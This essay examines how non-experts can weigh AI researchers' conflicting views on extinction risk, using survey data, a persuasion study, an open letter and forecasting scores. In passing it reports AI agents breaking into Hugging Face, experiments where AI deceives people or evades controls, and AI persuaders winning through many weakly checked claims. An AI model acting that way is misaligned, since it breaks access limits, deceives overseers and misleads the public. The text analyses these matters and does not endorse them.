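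Treating alignment as the relevant field would also favour one side, because people already worried about AI catastrophe are more likely to enter it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect similar self-selection among forecasters. Alignment researchers do run repeatable experiments on existing models, so it is partly unfair to compare asking them about extinction to asking phrenologists about personality, as a sceptic might. Their standing is a good reason to trust them on how those models behave, but a much weaker reason to trust them on the end of humanity.

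Honesty does not separate Hinton and LeCun either. Fraud and plagiarism are not at issue for either man. LeCun insulted Dario Amodei by calling him "deluded", but he didn't misstate an argument. Hinton's admission that such probabilities are wild guesses is a reason to trust him more, though it is also a reason to give his own figure less weight.

The test of responsiveness does not settle the dispute either. Hinton's range and LeCun's dismissal are both remarks to journalists, so a strict reading of Anderson's rule about peer review would count against both. The wider debate passes her test for repetition, because the chess comparison that people offer in answer to Gary Marcus has the form of a reply, and so does the objection to it. But an outsider would need an opinion about superintelligence to say which reply is better.

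Goldman's and Anderson's lists are more useful for deciding whose opinion to discount. Elon Musk's estimate is close to Hinton's, but Musk has not made a career in AI research, so his estimate deserves much less weight under Anderson's ranking of expertise.

An outsider could also test whether each expert knows the other's case. Goldman notes that, in a weaker sense of the word, an "expert" is anyone who knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, even if that person's own conclusion is wrong. A committee could ask Hinton to state LeCun's best argument, ask LeCun whether the statement was fair, and then reverse the roles. The answers would show whether either man had dismissed a case he had never studied, but not who is right about extinction.

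### Experts outside their own field

Nathan Ballantyne describes a common failing of eminent people in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Epistemic trespassers can judge well in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack competence. Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace. He also championed the health benefits of vitamin C, although medical experts denied them, as Ballantyne and Dunning recount in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*. His prizes did not show that he was a good judge of nutrition.

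In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) uses "trespassing" only for experts who settle a question in someone else's field by their own reading of the evidence. On his definition, an AI scientist trespasses by deciding alone that a pandemic scenario would work, or that it wouldn't, but not by reporting what virologists think of it or asking them awkward questions.

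Ballantyne calls questions that belong to several fields at once "hybridized". The essay *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable power, which requires knowledge of infrastructure engineering, climatology and other fields. An expert in one of those fields knows more than a layperson but still trespasses by answering the whole question alone. Experts from the different fields could answer it together.

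The chance of extinction from AI is a hybrid question of this kind, since it depends on biology, war and politics as well as machine learning. So both Hinton and LeCun trespass on other fields when they give an overall answer. This is the biggest problem for the most confident speakers. Anyone who has no concern at all must be sure that every route to catastrophe fails, including routes through fields they have never studied. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99%, must be sure that no defence in any of those fields will hold. This doesn't make the figures in the middle right, because there is no neutral figure to fall back on, and a speaker who says 10% has also chosen a number without knowing all the fields.

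*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that someone has to decide which experts own a question, and that Ballantyne does not settle who. It also complains that he neglects the possible benefits of trespassing. Both points apply to AI. If alignment researchers own the question of extinction, LeCun is a trespasser, but if the builders of AI systems own it, then many of the people who first worried about it were trespassers themselves. An outsider can avoid the quarrel over ownership by asking which step of the argument each speaker has worked on. LeCun's opinion deserves great weight on whether current methods will produce superhuman machines, and much less on whether such machines could win a war.

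### Whether the better persuader knows more

Goldman's indirect method works only if people who argue well tend to know more. Grundmann doubts that outsiders can use the method. He says a quack may raise objections and answer questions as fluently as a real expert, or more so. Checking whether the objections are good and the answers correct would pick out real experts, but only another expert could do that.

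His example is a German dispute about air pollution. The European Union limits nitrogen oxides to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2018 German cities were considering bans on diesel cars to meet the limit. The German Society for Pneumology, drawing on some 400 scientific papers, argued that concentrations below the limit also harm elderly and ill people. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler published a reply with 113 co-signatories, most of them doctors. They argued that if the limit made sense, smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher.

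In January 2019 Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly, citing numbers and many studies. Both were professors, and the audience was baffled. According to Grundmann, a few minutes on Wikipedia would have shown that Wichmann was a leading researcher on the effects of nitrogen oxides, whereas Köhler ran a hospital and had never researched them. The great majority of specialists also agreed with Wichmann.

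One television programme cannot show how often the more persuasive speaker is the less reliable one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence on what makes people change their minds. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for about 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral, and measured attitudes before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

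In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes about 14 points further than the neutral chat did. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and beat the canvassers by 5.9 points in the third experiment. Debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its suggestions still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence over the neutral chat, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

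The AI appears to have been more persuasive because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

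Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners hardly noticed whether a persuader was accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked just as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

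These experiments do not directly test Goldman's method. Participants heard only one side and did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, let alone the speaker's credentials. The subject was British policy, not a dispute between scientists. The researchers also did not vary the accuracy of claims independently, so the figures on accuracy are correlations. But the results suggest how the method could go wrong. If one speaker makes 37 claims and the other has time to answer 12, an outsider who counts unanswered points will find 25 in favour of the faster speaker, even if most of those 25 are false.

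A committee can partly guard against this by allowing each side a few written claims of fixed length, giving the other side a week to answer every one, and having someone check the facts. Limiting length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, though the experiments don't show that it made listeners better at spotting falsehoods. Waiting before deciding may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

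General scientific education is a less certain remedy. Ballantyne and Dunning describe research in which people who lacked a basic knowledge of scientific method tended to dismiss scientists, while people who knew the method well trusted them more. That trust would help someone choose between a scientist and a quack, but not between Hinton and LeCun, who are both scientists.

### The case against using these tests at all

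Levy thinks philosophers should give up trying to solve the novice/two-expert problem. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are signs of reliability and that people use them, but he objects that outsiders cannot use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help.

Levy argues that easy checks settle easy disputes, so a dispute that persists is usually one in which those checks have failed. Both sides have good debaters and people with credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to groups that spread doubt about established science. An outsider then has to ask harder questions, such as whether a critic's training is relevant. A physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate may seem to be speaking outside his expertise, but climate science draws heavily on physics, and only someone who knows both fields can tell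 whether he is. In Levy's view, a novice who answers such questions is doing the same thing as experts who stray outside their fields, with even less knowledge, and should not trust the result.

According to Levy, people in practice extend trust they already have. Those who trust the major universities and academies also trust the scientists these institutions honour. Climate sceptics do the same with their own institutions. Both groups check credentials, and reminding the sceptics to check them more carefully would not change their minds.

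Levy would therefore improve the environment in which people decide whom to trust. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges to replace personal reputation. He wants equivalents for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

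The best reply to Levy is that his remedy depends on the kind of judgement he tells outsiders to avoid. Somebody must decide which news sources are reliable and which experts are real before anyone can promote them. Many of those decisions would fall to legislators, who are novices too. Levy could answer that good institutions may grow from many small choices, as some trade associations did, without anyone having to judge every expert. That may be true over decades, but a legislator who must choose witnesses for a hearing on AI this year still has to compare experts using whatever tests are available.

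Levy also sets a high standard by asking for criteria that can show who is trusting well and who is trusting badly, although an outsider gains something from any test that does better than chance. If two experts seem equally likely to be right, and one passes a test that the better expert is 1.5 times as likely to pass as the worse one, the probability that this expert is right rises from 50% to 60%. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one. His argument is most convincing about tests that a dishonest side can prepare for. If an industry can pay for the best debaters, a smooth performance may even be a sign of the worse expert, and an outsider may not know it.

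The German dispute is a partial counterexample. It had reached national television and baffled the audience, yet viewers could still identify the better-qualified expert with a quick check of public sources. As Levy could point out, viewers who accept Wikipedia's account of a scientist's career are extending trust they already have, and Grundmann himself tells laypeople to begin by trusting science as an institution. But that trust did not help viewers choose between the two professors until they looked up which one did the research.

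The check worked because only one of the two men belonged to the field that studies nitrogen oxides. Hinton and LeCun belong to the same field and both hold its highest award. The same institutions have honoured both sides, unlike in Levy's usual example, where the public is divided between rival sets of institutions. An outsider who trusts these institutions has good reason to take each man seriously, but can't tell from their careers which of them is right about extinction.

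## Deciding how much agreement among experts counts

An outsider who can't choose between Hinton and LeCun by comparing their careers can ask how many other experts agree with each of them, but a thousand people who agree may together have no more evidence than one person has. People who fear a catastrophe cite surveys in which AI researchers give worrying odds of extinction, and a letter with more than a thousand signatures. Sceptics cite a survey in which hardly any researchers named extinction as their main worry.

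### When a further voice adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because their opinions are always the same. But someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers' agreement, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible after a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

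Goldman turns this into a test that uses likelihood ratios. The first expert who says "danger" gets an ordinary likelihood ratio, but the second expert's ratio must take the first expert's statement as given:

ratio for the second voice = P(second says "danger", given that the first did and the danger is real) ÷ P(second says "danger", given that the first did and the danger is not real)

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. This can happen even if the second expert doesn't always agree with the first. An expert who agrees with the first only 40% of the time adds no evidence by agreeing if that rate is the same whether or not the danger is real.

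A second expert can pass the test by reaching the conclusion separately, for instance through a different experiment. Goldman also accepts an expert who starts from the first one's reasons, looks for flaws the first one missed, and agrees only because the reasons hold up. So experts who read each other's work can still count as partly independent if they would have objected to any mistake they found.

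Suppose that ten experts judge independently, and that each says "danger" with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. Each expert's warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If all ten say "danger", the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Now suppose the first expert judges alone, and each of the other nine repeats the first expert's view with probability 0.9 and otherwise judges alone. Once the first has said "danger", each of the nine says it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 if the danger is real, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if it is not. Each therefore contributes a ratio of 0.96/0.93, or about 1.03, and the ratio for the whole group is 2 × (0.96/0.93)⁹, or about 2.7.

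| Chance that each of the nine copies the first | Ratio when all ten say "danger" | Where a danger that started at 1% ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.5 | about 13 | 12% |
| 0.9 | about 2.7 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 2% |

Even moderate copying destroys most of the evidence from agreement, but dissent keeps its full value. A member of the group who says "no danger" after the first has said "danger" cannot be copying, so that denial has the same ratio as an independent expert's, 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. One such dissenter cancels out more than 17 followers who agree.

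### Whether followers can count

Goldman asks only for partial independence, but Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks even this is too strict. He argues that an expert's opinion can sometimes add evidence without being independent, that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that "going by the numbers" is often defensible.

The principle looks weakest where followers choose whom to follow. Suppose a junior doctor repeats everything one consultant says, but picked that consultant after years of watching whose patients recovered. Her loyalty is then evidence that the consultant is reliable, and an outsider who dismissed her as a mere follower would miss it. Goldman's formula can still cover her case, because she is more likely to agree with a consultant who is right.

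Agreement among experts helps outsiders less with AI catastrophe than with medicine. Nobody has been able to see whose forecasts of extinction are right, so people who follow Hinton or LeCun on that question must have chosen for other reasons, such as fame or a similar outlook. Agreement helps more with claims about what AI systems can do now, because colleagues have seen who was right about such claims before.

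Coady also draws on economists' research into information cascades, in which sensible people copy each other. The numbers above are enough to start one. Suppose the experts speak in turn and begin at even odds. The first says "danger", which gives a ratio of 2. The second has private evidence against the danger, with a ratio of 0.57. The product is about 1.14, so the second expert reasonably concludes that danger is slightly more likely than not and also says "danger". The second would have said this whatever the private evidence was, so listeners learn nothing from it, and later experts are in the same position as the second. Collecting opinions before the experts hear each other's would prevent this. An anonymous survey comes much closer to doing so than an open letter, whose later signatories can see who has already signed.

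### What surveys of AI researchers found

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction is now more than three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal in October 2025 but reports answers collected in October 2023. They wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

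Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large figures. A different group of 661 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

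That can't be right, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But the mistake is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Reporting that "researchers doubled their estimate" would therefore be misleading, even though the median did double.

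Another change of wording had a larger effect on the mean. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, although this question told them to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The median was again 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023 the researchers' expected date for such machines moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median stayed at 5%. Many respondents may have used 5% more to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than to give an estimate.

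O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities because doing so treats them as able to predict the future. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take their own survey. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

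The 3% is a share of researchers and the 5% is a probability, so the two figures are not rival estimates. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance in the long run, and is sure that AI is already spreading lies, could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found out which concern researchers put first, which matters to anyone setting priorities, but their question didn't measure how likely those researchers think extinction is.

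Low response rates are a problem for both surveys. If everyone who ignored Grace and colleagues' invitation would have given extinction less than a 10% chance, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 7% instead of 47%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers hid the topic in the invitation and paid people to take part, and only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they took a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the results are too high. But 95% of respondents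 finished the survey, so few can have left in protest after starting.

People who chose to attend an event about extinction gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people at one Harvard event, who answered a slightly altered version of the same question before the event began.

Opinion among researchers may have shifted since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Both also concern what researchers want rather than how likely they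 think extinction is.

Close agreement is sometimes a sign of copying. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones. The human researchers' wide disagreement suggests that they were not all repeating one person's view, but it also means that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is.

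### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group tended to see future AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

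The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Field infers that better explanations might change sceptics' minds. That may be so, but familiarity may also be a result of concern, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and to keep reading, than people who find it silly. Grace and colleagues similarly found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, and the same two explanations are possible there.

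The safety researchers' agreement with each other deserves particular caution. Field's sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was also affiliated. If they all absorbed the argument from the same few texts, their agreement adds little to those texts. It would add a good deal if each had tried hard to refute the argument and failed, but a test of vocabulary can't show whether they did.

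### What the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show

In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) later gave 1,324.

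People can want the option of slowing down without expecting disaster, so the letter is only weak evidence that its signatories expect one.

The signatories were also far from independent. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134 and OpenAI employed 330, together 76% of the list. Anthropic's chief executive was among the first to sign, and thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI endorsing the idea. Most signatories were therefore agreeing with their own employers. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who probably have no technical evidence of their own.

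Many signatories were probably also reacting to the same event. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said it had forced the company to pause model training. The break-in is important evidence, but it is still one piece of evidence however many people react to it.

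The list also does not show how many employees saw the letter and chose not to sign. If a tenth of a company's 5,000 staff would worry about AI under any circumstances, 500 of them could sign whether or not the danger is real.

The support of rival companies counts in the letter's favour, because they do not automatically back each other's causes. Willison notes that Anthropic had stayed out of an industry letter defending openly released models shortly before. If an outsider treated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as four independent voices, each with the ratio of 2 from the earlier example, their agreement would have a combined ratio of 16. Even that is too high, because the companies were responding to the same incident and might all benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors.

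Outsiders should also avoid counting the same people twice. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda all signed in July. Their September warnings gave more detail about what they believed, but did not add three people to the total.

### Counting the sceptics

Sceptics can share sources too. Steven Pinker supervised Gary Marcus's doctorate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers, although Marcus makes arguments of his own. Shared training doesn't guarantee agreement, since LeCun once worked in Hinton's research group and the two disagree about the risk.

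Sceptics also borrow ideas from one another. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their survey data are new evidence, but their interpretation is partly borrowed, so a journalist who cited both teams as separate support for it would be counting one idea twice.

Employment could bias sceptics as easily as it biases people who give warnings. Researchers who build AI for a living have a reason to think it safe, and in Field's small sample, people in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share who put existential risk first, 3% overall, was much the same in universities and companies, so working in industry had no obvious effect on that answer.

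There is no scientific consensus on extinction from AI, as sceptics may also point out, but its absence is weak evidence against a claim that few people have yet had the means to test. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. An outsider who counted experts in 1900 would have found little support for him. Most people with so little support are not later proved right, so the example does not show that the warnings about AI are correct.

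### Counting sources instead of people

A better method is to ask each speaker what convinced them and group them by their answers. Everyone who cites the Hugging Face break-in belongs in one group, including columnists who only read about it. A team that ran its own tests forms another, and two laboratories that discover the same weakness separately count as two groups. People who can cite only someone else's opinion join that person's group, unless they have a record of choosing well whom to trust. Extra people within a group still add a little weight if they checked the evidence, because they make an undetected mistake less likely.

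Experts on each side of the extinction question draw on only a handful of sources. Those who warn of extinction rely mainly on experiments in which AI systems deceive people or evade controls, on the speed of recent progress, and on theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence. Sceptics rely on the limits they see in current methods and on the lack of a convincing account of how machines would kill everyone. An outsider can ask about each of these sources in an afternoon, but could not question a thousand signatories in that time.

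Agreement deserves extra weight when it comes from people with opposed interests or outlooks, because the same bias is unlikely to have misled them all. Hubinger and Marcus agree that today's models are not about to wipe out humanity, and an outsider can rely on that shared view more than on either man's view of later systems. Field's industry respondents leaned towards thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet on average they agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 48% of the researchers who expected advanced AI to do more good than harm still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

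## Scoring track records

Track records look like the most objective item on Goldman's list, because an outsider can compare an expert's predictions with what happened without following the expert's reasoning or counting who agrees. Both sides in the AI dispute appeal to the past. Sceptics say that doomsayers have always been wrong, and people who issue warnings reply that sceptics keep underestimating AI. Testing either claim requires a record of what each person predicted, for what date, and with what probability.

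### Two ways to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is neither right nor wrong when it happens, so a score has to measure how far off the forecast was. For one yes-or-no question, the Brier score is:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

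The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower log score is again better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.01% get nearly identical Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score therefore suits rare catastrophes better, although one bad miss can outweigh the rest of a record, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened gets an infinitely bad score.

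Under either rule, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance and announces a probability q. The expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)². Both this and the expected log score are lowest when q is 0.3. A cruder rule, such as scoring the plain gap between forecast and outcome, lacks this property. The expected gap is 0.3 + 0.4q, so the forecaster would do best by announcing 0% instead of 30%.

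The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included four AI questions whose answers are now known. Three are about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and each group is scored as a single forecaster.

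| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Probability given to the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| Probability given to the QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Probability given to the Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Average log score | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The experts did better on both scores, but both groups did much worse than someone who said 50% each time. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That is far too high because the four results are not independent. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. The institute also chose these questions because the results were surprising, and the experts' lead disappears when it includes the other questions.

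### Why ten quiet years settle so little

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade and another gives 1%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The first forecaster had given that outcome 90% and the second had given it 99%, so the likelihood ratio between them is:

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

An outsider who first found the two forecasters equally credible should now favour the calmer one by about 52% to 48%. If both repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take about 24 decades without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the calmer one. So if the catastrophe Hubinger warned of has not happened by 2036, people will have learned very little about whether 10% was a reasonable figure.

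Survival counts for much more against confident predictions. A forecaster who gave catastrophe a 90% chance in the same decade gave the quiet outcome only 10%, so the ratio against that person is 9.9. "They have been wrong before" is therefore a strong objection to anyone who predicted near-certain catastrophe by a date that has passed, such as the engineer in Newport's story who was sure in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. It is a weak objection to anyone who said 10%. For the same reason, sceptics get almost no credit for everyone still being alive. A record of extinction forecasts can only contain misses, because nobody would be left to score a correct one.

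Some of what people count as failed warnings were never forecasts of catastrophe. A proposal to regulate AI models above a certain size is a precaution, and so was OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, an early text generator. Other warnings are forecasts whose time frame has not ended. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043.

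### The tournament of 2022

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its participants about nearer events. From June to October 2022, 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in global risks, worked through 172 questions. They forecast individually, then refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

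Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. "Extinction" here includes any fall in the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
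| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Forecasts for earlier dates allow a closer comparison with Hubinger than those for 2100. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%, so the chance by 2036 can't be higher than that. Hubinger's figure is therefore at least nine times as high, rather than the three times found using the figures for 2100.

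Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions as "domain experts", and they were an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The readers also discussed a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or about these risks. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large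 enough to erase the gap between the two groups.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people search more freely for evidence that suits them when no result is due that could embarrass them. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation, since someone who fears only AI far more capable than today's has no reason to make unusual forecasts about next year.

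### What happened when the first questions came due

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On the four AI questions in the table of scores, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

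Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

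The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter, so neither sceptics nor worried researchers can claim that the better forecasters share their view. The test was weak, though, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and several had correlated outcomes, so chance could have hidden a modest link. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

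Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this does not prove that they also underestimated the danger. Their own answers suggest that expecting faster progress would still leave their estimate of the danger well below that of AI experts. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. On the same assumption, the estimate from the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%, six times the superforecasters' figure. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what powerful AI would do, and the test scores are little help with that.

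Superforecasters have misjudged AI progress more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that they underestimated AI's test scores by the widest margins in contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts also started too low but had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' had not.

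### Newer panels and the surprises of 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

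Hardly anyone had expected AI to solve such a mathematics problem so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was clearly wrong, though the forecast concerned mathematics and not his argument about how machines could defeat humanity.

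The panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress in software. In the spring of 2026, it forecast the longest programming task that AI would complete four times out of five by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

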